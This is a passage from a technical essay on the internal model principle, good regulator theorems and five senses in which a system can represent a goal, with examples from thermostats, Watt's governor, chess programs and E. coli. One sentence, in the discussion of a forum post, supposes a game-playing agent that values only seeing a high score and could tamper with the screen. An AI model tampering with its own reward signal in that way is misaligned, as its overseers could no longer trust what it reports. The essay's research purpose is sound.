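They object first to the requirement that the controller run autonomously whenever the system is on target, because many working controllers don't. For example, a thermostat that has to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C might switch the heater on when the temperature falls below 20 °C and off when it rises above 24 °C, while draughts make the temperature vary unpredictably in between. All of this happens within the target range, so the controller has to keep responding to the room even when it is on target. Baltieri and colleagues point out that this happens whenever there is noise and the target includes a margin for error.

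Their other main objection is to a requirement that Wonham includes in internal stability, that each exosystem state correspond to exactly one state of the settled system, which they find "hard to motivate in practice". For example, suppose a dial steps through six positions in order, A, B, C, A′, B′ and C′, and each primed position gives the same heat as its unprimed counterpart. The dial regulates the room perfectly, but in mild weather it may be at A or A′, so the weather doesn't determine its position. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, even though the dial contains everything the three-position dial did, plus one useless bit of memory.

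Baltieri and colleagues therefore prove a theorem without this requirement. They define a model as a map from one system onto another, usually simpler, system that preserves the dynamics. They show that if a controller regulates perfectly and is autonomous when on target, it models the whole settled system, which consists of the exosystem, the plant and the controller itself. The extra assumption is needed only to turn this into a model of the exosystem alone. They regard the version without it as the stronger result.

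But the conclusion can be very weak, because the theorem doesn't assume detectability, so the model may leave out almost everything. A heater with a single fixed setting has only one state, so every system maps onto it. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge such *trivial* models, in which the controller and everything else evolve independently, so that the controller's state gives no information about the rest. They also stress that the map is part of an outside designer's description of the two systems. The map shows that the controller's workings reflect those of the whole, but it doesn't identify a mechanism inside the controller that does the modelling.

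Even the exosystem may exist only in the description. Baltieri and colleagues quote Wonham's remark that it is a "convenient fiction" for specifying which signals the controller must handle.

They then connect this idea of a model with Bayesian filtering, the standard way to track a changing state that can't be seen directly. A Bayesian filter starts with a belief about the hidden state, predicts how the state will change, and corrects the prediction with each new observation. On this reading, each state of a controller is a belief that the outside world is in one of the states that map to it. With the rain included, position A is the belief that the weather is mild and either wet or dry. When the dial moves to B, the belief becomes that the weather is cool and either wet or dry. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

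Baltieri and colleagues proved that every such model of an autonomous system is a consistent Bayesian filter, though an unusually limited one, because its observations have no effect. Someone tracking the weather would rule out "dry" on seeing rain, but the dial's belief changes only as time passes. Its beliefs also never overlap. Cognitive scientists usually use "internal model" to mean a system that learns from its observations, and the internal model principle doesn't establish that kind of model.

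Ruffini loosens the notion of a model in another way, requiring only that the world and the regulator share algorithmic information. Roughly, this means that a description of both together is shorter than two separate descriptions. Ruffini's result doesn't require linearity or a division into exosystem and plant, but it treats good regulation as evidence of shared information and doesn't imply that any part of the regulator changes in step with the world.

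### A model that an observer supplies

The thermostat with a tolerance band does fit a theorem that four of the same researchers published later in 2025. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the slogan that every good regulator has a model but change what having a model means.

The general version starts with an agent, an environment and a *good set* *G* of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if *G* has a non-empty subset *R* that the system never leaves once inside. The error need not be zero, and the agent need not be autonomous or observe everything about its environment.

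For the thermostat, assume the room warms when the heater is on, cools when it is off, and never changes by more than a degree between readings. *G* contains every temperature from 19 to 25 °C. We can choose *R* so that the room is between 19 and 24 °C when the heater is on, and between 20 and 25 °C when it is off. If the heater is on and the room warms past 24 °C, the thermostat switches the heater off. The temperature is at most 25 °C, so the system is still in *R*. The same reasoning works at the lower end.

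The *belief map* assigns to each state of the agent all the environment states that *R* pairs with it. For example, the heater being on counts as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24 °C. Virgo and colleagues show that such beliefs always update consistently, meaning that whatever the agent does and senses, its new belief includes every environment state that someone reasoning from the old belief would still consider possible. The thermostat's two beliefs overlap, and a new reading can switch it from one to the other, so this is already closer to ordinary belief than the dial's fixed cycle.

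A *normative map* assigns to each agent state the environment states paired with it in *G*, which are those in which the agent's goal counts as met. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs that always imply its goal is being met.

This general result needs few assumptions because it puts little inside the agent. Virgo and colleagues say that the belief and normative maps are just *R* and *G* "in disguise". The observer chooses *G*, and another observer could choose differently. The same thermostat also keeps the room between 0 and 40 °C, so an observer who chose that wider good set would give it a different goal without changing its wiring. We therefore can't use the theorem to discover which goal a system has, but it does define precisely when a proposed goal is consistent with the system's dynamics.

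Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop as a test case. It has one state and does nothing, yet it holds the door. The theorem assigns it an unchanging belief that the door is in one of the states in *R*. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue and witness, and conclude that any theorem of the form "every good regulator has a model" has to allow for trivial models. The important property is therefore how much an agent's attributed beliefs vary with its state, and they leave open how to measure this.

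### A bicycle and a rock

Thobani argues that a definition of "internal model" that includes trivial cases is too broad to support any claim that agents need models. The first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring on bumpy ground.

The exosystem is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the change in that height to the next moment, the controller is the spring, and the plant is the frame. Regulation is perfect when the frame is level. In Thobani's set-up, each change in height is half the previous one until it is small enough to count as zero, so the ground eventually becomes flat. The spring's length and its change correspond one-to-one to the height of the ground and its change. The error signal is the change in the force on the spring, which is zero on flat ground. All four of Wonham's assumptions hold, so the spring "models" the ground. But the spring doesn't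 use this correspondence for anything, and it would no longer track the terrain if lifted off the ground, because it gets its information moment by moment from the ground.

The natural reply is to strengthen the theorem by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. This would exclude the spring and the outdoor thermometer that turns the dial. Thobani answers that people who cite the principle as proof that brains need models don't check whether this condition holds, and that some trivial cases still satisfy it.

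The example is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate, one each hour. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock permanently up the beach. If it is low, it drags the rock permanently to the seabed. The rock is also slightly radioactive, so its radioactivity shows how much time has passed. Its location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and together with the time, this determines the height of every later wave. The rock's states can be pooled into two groups. One contains "on the beach at an even hour" and "on the seabed at an odd hour", and the other contains the remaining combinations. The rock is in the first group exactly when the wave is high. It therefore meets the definition of an internal model, even though the sea has no effect on it after the first wave.

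If the exosystem is deterministic, the construction works for any system that contains a clock and some record of the exosystem's initial state. It resembles an old argument in the philosophy of mind that, under a loose enough definition, a rock carries out every computation.

Thobani thinks a person generally couldn't use the rock to predict the waves, because the clock never repeats a state and a list of all the states in each group would be infinitely long. This argument is less convincing for waves that simply alternate, because a person could calculate the hour from the rock's radioactivity and check whether it is even, though that person would be supplying most of the model.

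Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that something uses. The agent must be able to exploit the match between the model's variables and the world's, and the match should help explain why the agent succeeds. Requiring complete causal separation from the outside world would be too strict, since any controller with error feedback responds to that world again as soon as it goes off course.

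The rock fails this standard because nothing depends on its match with the waves. The three-position dial comes closer to meeting it, since the room stays at 20 °C only because the next position suits the next period's weather. An integrator is similar, since its running total directly sets the heat that offsets the cold. These are still very limited models that can't be used to compare possible actions, but keeping the temperature steady does depend on the match. The objection is therefore strongest against using the abstract theorem as a general proof, and weaker against the engineering examples that inspired it.

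### What the theorem leaves out

An agent that pursues a goal acts on the world, but Wonham's theorem doesn't require the controller to act. The function α describes how everything changes together, without separating the controller's effect on the plant from the plant's effect on the controller. In the 1976 form, as *The Internal Model Principle* explains it, the system only has to stay in the good states once it is in them. A correctly set wall clock would then qualify as the controller of our room, with the heater and its dial as part of the environment. The clock stays in step with the weather and the room stays at 20 °C, but the clock has no effect on the temperature.

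The theorem also doesn't explain how a system reaches its target. The 2018 version assumes that every starting state leads to the settled set, and the three clauses describe only what happens when the error is zero. In the dial example, the rule "stay put if the room is wrong" brings the room to 20 °C. This rule isn't part of the internal model, which consists only of the cycle from A to B to C.

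The controller also doesn't need a model of the states it is steering away from. The dial's copy covers three of the nine combinations of weather and dial position, all of them good. An agent that has to get from a bad situation to a good one seems to need some information about bad situations and which actions lead out of them. A state is also either in the target set or outside it, so the theorem can't describe an agent that prefers 17 °C to 12 °C on the way to 20 °C.

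A copy of the world's structure can even arise without any target. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) consider a robot whose internal state changes with its motor commands and sensor readings. They call the robot *surpriseless* if command sequences that lead to the same internal state always lead to the same sensor reading. For example, a robot might move round a ring of three rooms painted red, green and blue, counting its steps. If the count restarts after every three steps, it always determines the colour the robot sees. If it restarts after every two, the same count sometimes comes with red and sometimes with blue.

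Weinstein and colleagues prove that, if the robot can always return to any situation it has been in, it is surpriseless exactly when its internal states match the environment's. Matching here means that each command takes matching states to matching states with the same sensor reading. The robot that counts in threes therefore contains a copy of the ring, even though no room is better than another and the robot has no destination.

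## What it can mean to represent a goal

The robot in the ring of rooms can match its surroundings perfectly without having a destination. Suppose a second robot does have one, and drives to the kitchen from wherever it starts in an office building. Saying that this robot represents the kitchen as its goal could mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

### Five senses

The weakest claim is that the robot has an *attributed goal*, one that an observer can consistently ascribe to it based only on its behaviour. Usually many goals fit the same behaviour. If the building's only fridge is in the kitchen, a robot looking for the fridge would make the same trips.

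A *recoverable goal* is one that an observer can work out from the agent's full policy, the rule for what it would do after any sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. To show that a goal is recoverable, we have to know the environment, list the candidate goals and show that only one fits the policy. We can answer the question about the fridge from the full policy, because it covers what the robot would do if someone moved the fridge to the library. But a robot in the kitchen whose full policy is "never move" might have the goal of staying there, saving its battery or avoiding collisions. The policy fits all three goals, so they are attributable but not recoverable.

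A *decodable goal* is one that an observer can read from the agent's internal state without working through what the agent would do in every situation. Suppose the robot steers by a table that lists an arrow for each square metre of floor. Anyone with the whole table can trace the arrows to the kitchen, so the goal is recoverable. It isn't decodable, even though the table is inside the robot, because tracing all the arrows is a way of working through the policy, and no entry in the table or anything else in the robot's memory stands for the kitchen. To show that a goal is decodable, we would need a single rule that correctly identifies the goal from the internal state across many runs with different goals, including runs we didn't use to find the rule.

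An *operative goal variable* is an internal quantity that redirects behaviour towards a correspondingly different outcome when someone changes it. Suppose the robot receives its destination by radio, copies it into a maintenance log and separately loads the right table of arrows. The log makes the goal decodable, but if an engineer changes "kitchen" to "library" in the log, the robot still drives to the kitchen. Evidence for an operative goal variable therefore has to come from an intervention that redirects the robot, because merely disrupting it, for example by cutting a motor cable, also changes where it ends up.

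In the strongest sense, representing a goal means having an *explicit objective*, which is an internal criterion for scoring options and choosing among them. The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires one. Suppose the robot stores one table of arrows for each room, and a number in its memory selects the table. Changing the number from 4 to 9 sends the robot to the library, so the number is an operative goal variable, but the robot never compares options. A robot with an explicit objective might plan five routes on a map, score each by where it ends and how long it takes, and follow the one with the best score. To establish that a robot has an explicit objective, we would have to find the options, their scores and the step that chooses among them, and show that a new scoring rule makes the same machinery choose differently.

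A system can represent a goal in a stronger sense but not in a weaker one. If the robot's motors fail, we can still decode the goal from its log, but we can no longer infer it from its behaviour. Doubling every score in an explicit objective changes none of the system's choices, so we can't determine which of the two scoring rules it uses even if we know its full policy.

### Attributing a goal from behaviour alone

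The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical version inspired by this idea, which makes it possible to prove how little is required to attribute a goal to a system.

One account of goals starts with a system's policy. An observer then proposes a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions and returns observations. It also produces a success signal, which the system never receives. If no other policy has a higher chance of succeeding at least once in it, the observer may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success. The imaginary environment needn't resemble the real one.

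Every system qualifies for some attribution of this kind. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. A stricter test would require the policy to be the *only* optimal one, but McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy passes this test and no others do. If a policy that acts at random is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can't be the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which the first departure from that policy rules out success. The robot with a single table of arrows therefore has the only optimal policy for the goal of following its arrows. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the formal proofs.

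McGregor and colleagues call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it rules out recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They doubt that anyone would learn much by attributing to a system the goal of doing exactly what it does. But their framework provides no way to rank attributions, so it can't be used to show that "reach the kitchen" is a better explanation than "follow the arrows". They suspect that considering limits on memory or computation might make a ranking possible.

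The framework also shows how closely the beliefs attributed to a system depend on the goals attributed to it. Suppose that on its first step a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and lands in situation X, and otherwise lands in situation Y without succeeding. It can't tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y only action B would bring a first. Only one success is needed and a second adds nothing, so the best choice is B. An observer who starts watching after the first step can explain this choice by saying that the system believes it is in Y, even though X is nine times as likely. The attributed beliefs still follow Bayes' rule, but they are also conditioned on the system not having succeeded yet.

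An observer can recover a goal only by ruling out most of these alternatives in advance. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually do this by assuming that they know the environment. McGregor and colleagues note that the problem is famously underspecified even then.

An attributed goal also gives little reason to expect the same pattern of behaviour in new circumstances. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that arguments about AI risk therefore can't rest on the intentional stance alone. Those arguments concern situations that nobody has observed, where a goal that fits the observed behaviour may not predict what the system does. jbkjr replied that we could require the attribution to keep working in new situations, but agreed that this would take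 assumptions about the system's architecture or training. Shah accepted this, though the predictions would then depend mostly on those assumptions.

### Attribution that looks inside

A stricter approach is to check whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do this using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard kind of decision problem. In a POMDP, an agent's actions affect how a hidden state changes, and the agent receives observations that depend on that state. Rewards depend on the hidden state and the action, and a solution maximizes the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

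Biehl and Virgo's definition has two conditions. First, an *interpretation map* assigns a probability distribution over the hidden states to each of the machine's internal states. When an input moves the machine into a new internal state, the new distribution must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule. Second, the machine's output in each internal state must be the optimal action for the distribution assigned to that state.

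They illustrate this with a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a single number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. From 0, one input moves the number to 0.25 and the other to about 0.67, as Bayes' rule requires in Sondik's problem. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is above.

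The number inside the machine therefore works as a belief, but no part of the machine holds the rewards. They matter only because the designer used them to help choose the threshold of 0.1188. Doubling all the rewards would not change the threshold. Biehl and Virgo point out that the machine never observes the rewards and that neither the rewards nor the hidden states need to exist physically. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct, so the machine may act poorly in its real surroundings.

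This definition constrains a machine's internal workings more than McGregor and colleagues' framework does, but it also allows trivial cases. For any deterministic machine, we can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own state and set the reward to 1 for the output the machine actually gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine then has correctly updated beliefs and always acts optimally. Under this definition, a traffic light counts as being certain of its place in the cycle and wanting to show the colour it shows. Like general definitions of a model, this one covers many uninteresting cases along with the interesting ones.

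### The dispute over Watt's governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a roughly steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does this without representing anything, and that minds may work in a similar way. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (Hutson, 2021) describes how van Gelder contrasted the governor with a computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. The governor's arms and the engine instead affect each other continuously, with no such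 sequence of steps, and engineers describe them with a pair of linked differential equations.

William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed. Van Gelder had said that correlation alone isn't enough for representation. Bechtel agreed, but pointed out that a third part, the valve, uses the angle as an indicator of the speed. Van Gelder had also said that the angle lags behind the speed, so the two don't correlate properly. Bechtel answered that a representation can be wrong and still be a representation. He also rejected the objection that the relationship is too subtle and complex to count as representation, arguing that an angle can stand for a speed while each continuously affects the other.

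Hutson sides with Bechtel but tries to explain why the claim feels odd. The arms push the valve shut by force, whereas we normally think of a representation as carrying information. Hutson suggests asking whether something physically different could carry the same information. An electrical speed sensor and a motorized valve could do the arms' job, so by this test the angle counts as a representation.

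Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, show that even a much richer description fits the governor. They use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts its observations and acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. In their description, the governor observes its arm angle ψ and has a model in which the angle tends towards a value ψ₀. They assume that the predicted angle settles at ψ₀ almost immediately. Reducing the prediction error then gives a rule for the action *a*,

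*a*′ = −*c*(ψ − ψ₀),

where *c* is a positive constant. With a suitable *c*, this is the standard equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium. The goal appears here as a prediction that the governor acts to make true.

But they call it a "category mistake" to look for this model inside the governor. The model contains noise terms, which express an observer's uncertainty, and a rate of settling that the observer chose for convenience. No part of the governor corresponds to either. They add that we could equally describe the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) says that the governor is a model from an outside observer's perspective, but doesn't *have* one. The commentary's test for having a model is whether the hypothesis that a system has one leads to new predictions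 that can be checked.

The dispute over the arm angle matters less to our question than it may seem, because if the angle represents anything, it represents the engine's actual speed, not the speed it should have. If someone pushes the arms outwards, the valve closes and the engine slows, but it returns to its old speed when the person lets go. Changing the arm angle therefore disturbs the governor without changing the speed it is set to maintain.

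The gear ratio between flywheel and spindle behaves differently. In the equations that Baltieri and colleagues use, the settled speed is

ω₀ = √(*gk* / (*n*²*lG*)),

where *g* is gravity, *k* relates the arms' height to the engine's torque, *n* is the gear ratio, *l* is the arms' length and *G* is the load on the engine. Doubling *n* halves the speed. By the letter of the definition, then, the gear ratio is an operative goal variable, though someone who expects a goal to be easy to change may not want to count a cogwheel. The equation also shows that there is no single target speed, since a 21% heavier load lowers the settled speed by about 9%. Like the proportional controller in the heated room, the governor leaves an error, so the internal model principle's necessity result doesn't apply to it.

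### A table, an instruction and an evaluation function

A lookup table would play chess perfectly if it listed a winning move for every position that has one, and a drawing move wherever a draw is the best possible result. An observer who has the whole table and knows the rules can work out that it plays to win. But no part of the table stands for winning. Changing one entry changes only one move, so making the table play to lose would mean rewriting most of it.

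A *goal-conditioned policy* receives a description of its goal as an input, like the robot that receives its destination by radio. A comment on Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) describes one example, a kind of neural network called a decision transformer. A developer trains it to predict the actions in recordings of games, such as Atari games. To make it play, the developer specifies that the player eventually wins and asks for the next action. Changing the specified outcome can change the play, so the network's internal copy of that outcome, if it has one, is a good candidate for an operative goal variable. Yet the network has no utility function or reward function, may provide no way to obtain the probability of a win, and doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to one. Other goal-conditioned policies might score options internally, since the term specifies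 only a policy's inputs and outputs.

A traditional chess program has an explicit objective. It generates the legal moves, follows the possible replies several moves ahead and scores each resulting position, for instance by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn. It then picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search looks for ways to lose pieces.

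However, the program's explicit objective isn't quite the goal a spectator would attribute to it. If the programmer mistakenly values a bishop at 30 points, the program will protect its bishops even when doing so loses the game. A spectator might still conclude that it is trying to win and playing badly.

| | Steam governor | Perfect chess table | Goal-conditioned policy | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
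| Attributed goal | Steady speed | Winning | The instructed outcome | Winning |
| Recoverable goal | A speed for each load | Yes, given the rules | Usually, by varying the instruction | Up to differences that change no move |
| Decodable goal | From gear ratio and other dimensions | No | If it stores the instruction | Yes |
| Operative goal variable | The gear ratio, arguably | No | If a stored instruction steers it | The evaluation function |
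| Explicit objective | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes |

The governor arguably satisfies a stronger sense than the perfect chess table, so these senses don't measure how capable a system is.

### Target, score or model

Bechtel distinguishes what a representation stands for from its *format*, and the format of a goal affects what an investigator should look for. The simplest format is a target state, such as the kitchen's coordinates. It defines success but doesn't by itself rank the failures. A scoring function gives every state a number, so a planner can prefer stopping outside the kitchen to stopping in the car park. But an investigator who can read the scoring function may not be able to tell what the target is. For example, "the higher the better" is a complete scoring function for places on a map, but finding the highest point may still take a long search.

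Scoring functions can also differ in what they score. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post that classifies agents by what they value, distinguishes between scoring states of the environment, the agent's observations, its internal states and its actions. For example, a game-playing agent might value having a high score or only seeing one on the screen. The difference would matter if the agent could tamper with the screen.

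The post quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's example of a machine that chooses a chess move for a person. The person may want it to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game or to earn the person's research team respect. Any of these preferences could lead the machine to castle, so the move alone doesn't show which one it is serving. The post also describes two agents that can't be told apart even by their full policies. They are "behaviorally identical but mechanistically distinct", because one scores individual actions and the other scores whole decision rules.

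*On Goal-Models* proposes a third format. A *goal-model* is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo takes the idea from predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference, in which beliefs and goals are both models that generate predictions. Because beliefs and goals share this form, it makes sense to speak of the distance between how the world is and how the agent wants it to be, and of moving to reduce that distance.

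Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". A utility function typically scores any possible world on a few simple features, such as people's welfare. An architect's idea of a great cathedral contains far more detail about how the parts fit together, but it may be no help in deciding which of two mediocre cathedrals is better, or whether to gamble on one of them. Ngo compares acting on such an idea to guiding a rocket, which repeatedly checks whether it is on course and corrects its path without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

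Steering by small corrections seems to work best close to the goal. A school pupil who wants to run a large company can't get there that way and first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. Ngo suggests that the criteria for such choices may come from another steering process, in which people keep their lives consistent with their idea of who they are.

Ngo calls the proposal "fairly inchoate", partly because there is no agreed account of what a world model is. But if some agents do store their goals this way, an investigator who looks only for a scoring function could miss them. A system that never scores one plan against another could still use a detailed model of the desired outcome to guide every correction, which would make that model an operative goal variable.

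## Where the goal sits in a regulator

Every version of the internal model principle takes the target as a premise. In the linear theorem, the target is the matrix *Q*, which extracts the reference from the exosystem's state. In the general version, it is the set *K* of states with zero error. Wonham lets *K* be any set of states, as long as the system ends up inside it. Neither proof derives *Q* or *K* from any property of the controller.

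The controller needn't contain the target either. The room's integral controller only adds up the shortfall, *n*′ = *r* − *x*, and the 20 °C setpoint doesn't appear in that rule. If the occupant turns the setpoint up to 25 °C on a −10 °C day, the total climbs from 30 to 35 and the same controller holds the room at 25 °C. In the theorem, the thermostat dial on which the 20 is marked is part of the exosystem, along with the weather, even though the dial and the controller are usually in the same case. The controller receives only the difference between setpoint and temperature.

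The theorem does require the controller to model the *kind* of reference. An integrator suits constant references, and Sepulchre and colleagues stress that it needs no calibration, because the equation "rate of change equals zero" generates every constant. This is convenient for engineers, but it means the model has no adjustable number that could represent the setpoint.

Other signals need an exact generator. If the occupant wants the temperature to rise and fall by 2 degrees over the day, the controller needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period. It must therefore contain the rhythm of the goal, but not the temperatures. Finding the oscillator doesn't show that the goal has a daily rhythm, because the controller built earlier for a daily wave in the weather would follow this timetable unchanged.

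Wonham illustrates the principle with Mark Twain, who trained as a pilot on the Mississippi and learned from his teacher to steer by the shape of the river in his head. That shape serves as the internal model, and it is the same whether the boat is bound for St Louis or New Orleans.

### A total of 30

Once the room has settled, the integrator's total is *n* = *r* − *d*, the setpoint minus the outdoor temperature. A total of 30 could mean a setpoint of 20 °C on a −10 °C day or a setpoint of 25 °C on a −5 °C day, so the total encodes neither the goal nor the disturbance alone. Knowing the outdoor temperature isn't quite enough to recover the setpoint, because the total also depends on the heater. With the heater that is 10% too strong, the total in the first case is 27.3.

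Watching the controller for longer doesn't help. For a constant setpoint, the regulation error *e* = *x* − *r* obeys

*e*′ = −*e* + *u* + (*d* − *r*),

and the setpoint and the weather appear only in the combination *d* − *r*. Suppose the occupant turns the setpoint up by 5 degrees. The controller then receives exactly the same errors, moment by moment, as it would if the setpoint had stayed where it was, the weather had turned 5 degrees colder and someone had let the room cool by 5 degrees at the same time. Even a complete record of its inputs and internal states couldn't tell us which of these happened.

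For this reason, control theorists treat references and disturbances as largely interchangeable. Bin and colleagues cover both with one definition of regulation, in which a system's output settles at a fixed value whatever the input. They note that engineers would call this disturbance rejection or tracking, depending on what the output represents. The symmetry isn't perfect, because a controller that faces only disturbances may not need the full internal model, as Laakkonen points out.

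Changing the integrator's total, *n*, doesn't change the goal. If an engineer resets *n* from 30 to 35 while the room is at 20 °C, the room warms to about 22.7 °C over the next four and a half hours. Because the room is above 20 °C, the total falls, and the room returns to 20 °C. If the engineer instead turns the dial from 20 to 25, the room warms to 25 °C and stays there. The dial is therefore an operative goal variable and the total isn't, although the theorem requires the total and not the dial.

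### What the error signal provides

Wonham shows that robust perfect regulation requires error feedback, which is the closest the theory comes to a result about goals. A controller that achieves such regulation must receive information about whether the plant is on target. In the linear theorem this information must be complete, meaning that a fixed operation on the controller's measurements recovers the regulated variable. An investigator examining such a controller can therefore expect to find a signal, or a combination of signals, that is zero when the goal is met.

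The investigator could use that signal to find the goal by experiment, varying the room's temperature with a separate heater until the signal reaches zero and then reading a thermometer. This requires access to the room as well as the controller. The signal alone does not describe the goal, because an error of −3 fits both a room at 17 °C with a setpoint of 20 °C and a room at 22 °C with a setpoint of 25 °C, and the signal is zero for every goal when the controller succeeds.

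Whatever computes *r* − *x* must have *r* available, but *r* can be outside the agent. For example, a warehouse robot can follow a painted line by measuring how far it has drifted to the left or right. The robot has an error signal, but the route is on the floor, so repainting the line sends the robot somewhere else without changing anything inside it.

The general theorem requires even less. The three-position dial met its requirement with a single yes-or-no signal, which doesn't show how far the room is from its target or in which direction.

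So robust regulation gives us a signal that vanishes on success, but no stored description of success. If the target is constant and nothing outside the system supplies it, something inside must set it. Living cells are the obvious place to look, because nobody sets their targets from outside.

### A bacterium's baseline

*E. coli* finds food by detecting whether the concentration of an attractant is rising as it swims. Its receptors control the activity of a kinase, a signalling protein that affects how the cell moves. A sudden rise in attractant lowers this activity, and the cell tends to keep going. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, the activity returns to its old level. Biologists call this return *adaptation*, and call it perfect if the return is exact.

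In control terms, the attractant is the disturbance and the kinase activity is the regulated variable. The integrator is a chemical record on the receptors themselves. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, describe how one enzyme, CheR, attaches methyl groups to the receptors and another, CheB, removes them. More methyl groups make the receptors more active. In a model due to Barkai and Leibler, CheR works at a steady rate whatever the receptors are doing, while CheB works only on active receptors. In simplified form, the number *m* of methyl groups obeys

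*m*′ = *R* − *BA*,

where *A* is the fraction of receptors that are active and *R* and *B* measure the strength of the two enzymes. The number stops changing only when *A* = *R*/*B*.

Suppose *R* is 2 methyl groups per second and *B* is 6. The activity then settles at 1/3. If a dose of attractant lowers the activity to 0.1, CheB removes only 0.6 groups per second while CheR still adds 2. Methyl groups accumulate until the activity returns to 1/3. The attractant doesn't appear in the equation, so it can't affect the final activity.

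Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), identified this mechanism as integral feedback. They used it to explain why adaptation stays precise despite large changes in the amounts and reaction rates of the cell's components, as earlier theory and experiments by Barkai, Leibler and others had found. Such changes can shift the baseline, but the cell still returns to it precisely. In the simplified model, 50% more CheR moves the baseline from 1/3 to 1/2, and the cell then returns to 1/2 as exactly as it did to 1/3.

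The number of methyl groups is ambiguous in the same way as the integrator's total of 30. A cell has more methyl groups if there is more attractant around, but also if it has more CheR and hence a higher baseline. The baseline depends on the ratio of the two enzymes' strengths.

This baseline is the regulator's target, and the theorem concerns only that target, not the bacterium's apparent goal of reaching food. At the baseline, as Bin and colleagues explain, the cell moves purely at random. Returning to it is useful because it leaves the cell ready to detect the next change. We could find the integrator, the error and the setpoint in this system without finding anything that stands for food.

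### An integrator without a controller

Francis and Wonham's theorem is awkward to apply to a cell because it assumes a system already divided into a plant and a controller, while a cell regulates itself. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003), also notes that the kind of robustness in the theorem would require *E. coli* to keep adapting perfectly even with arbitrary direct connections between attractant and motors, which would be hard to test experimentally.

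Sontag's theorem assumes *signal detection* instead of the division and the robustness. This means that the output must react to sudden changes in the input before it settles back. More exactly, the output's first derivative, or a higher one, must depend directly on the input's current value, and this dependence must never vanish. The theorem also requires some technical conditions, which linear systems satisfy automatically, and inputs that keep returning close to where they started, as constants and sinusoids do but ramps don't.

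The conclusion is that a change of variables splits the system into two parts, one of which receives only the output. When the output stays at its target, this part can generate every input the system adapts to.

The heated room shows how this works. Suppose we know only how the weather affects the room's deviation from its setpoint under integral control. The transfer function for this is *s*/(*s*² + *s* + 1). Dividing the denominator by the numerator gives

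*s*² + *s* + 1 = (*s* + 1)*s* + 1,

with quotient *s* + 1 and remainder 1. Sontag shows that such a system is equivalent to a loop with 1/(quotient) going forwards and (remainder)/(numerator) feeding back. Here those are 1/(*s* + 1), which is the room, and 1/*s*, which is the integrator. The zero of the whole system has become a pole of the feedback part, and nobody had to say in advance which part was the controller. The open-loop controller from earlier fails the signal-detection condition, because with the heater exactly as specified the weather never shows up in the room's temperature at all.

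The target does not appear in this theorem either. Sontag writes regulation as *y* → 0 and calls the choice of zero "merely a matter of convention", since we can always subtract the desired value first. This holds mathematically, but in a cell something physical has to do the subtracting. In Sontag's chemotaxis example, the number to subtract is the sum of two constants in the reaction equations.

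Sometimes the subtraction is hard to find anywhere. In an *incoherent feedforward loop*, a common arrangement in cells, an input promotes an output directly and also promotes an intermediate substance that inhibits it. With convenient numbers in place of the four rate constants in Bin and colleagues' version, the intermediate *v* and output *y* obey

*v*′ = *u* − 2*v* and *y*′ = *u*/*v* − *y*.

If the input *u* is 3, then *v* settles at 1.5 and *y* at 2. If *u* jumps to 30, *y* rises sharply at first, but *v* increases to 15 and *y* returns to 2. The circuit adapts perfectly, yet *y* has no effect on *v*, so no part of the circuit measures the output. Sontag's theorem still applies. The quantity *z* = *y* − ln *v* satisfies *z*′ = 2 − *y*, so it integrates the error, even though no single substance corresponds to it.

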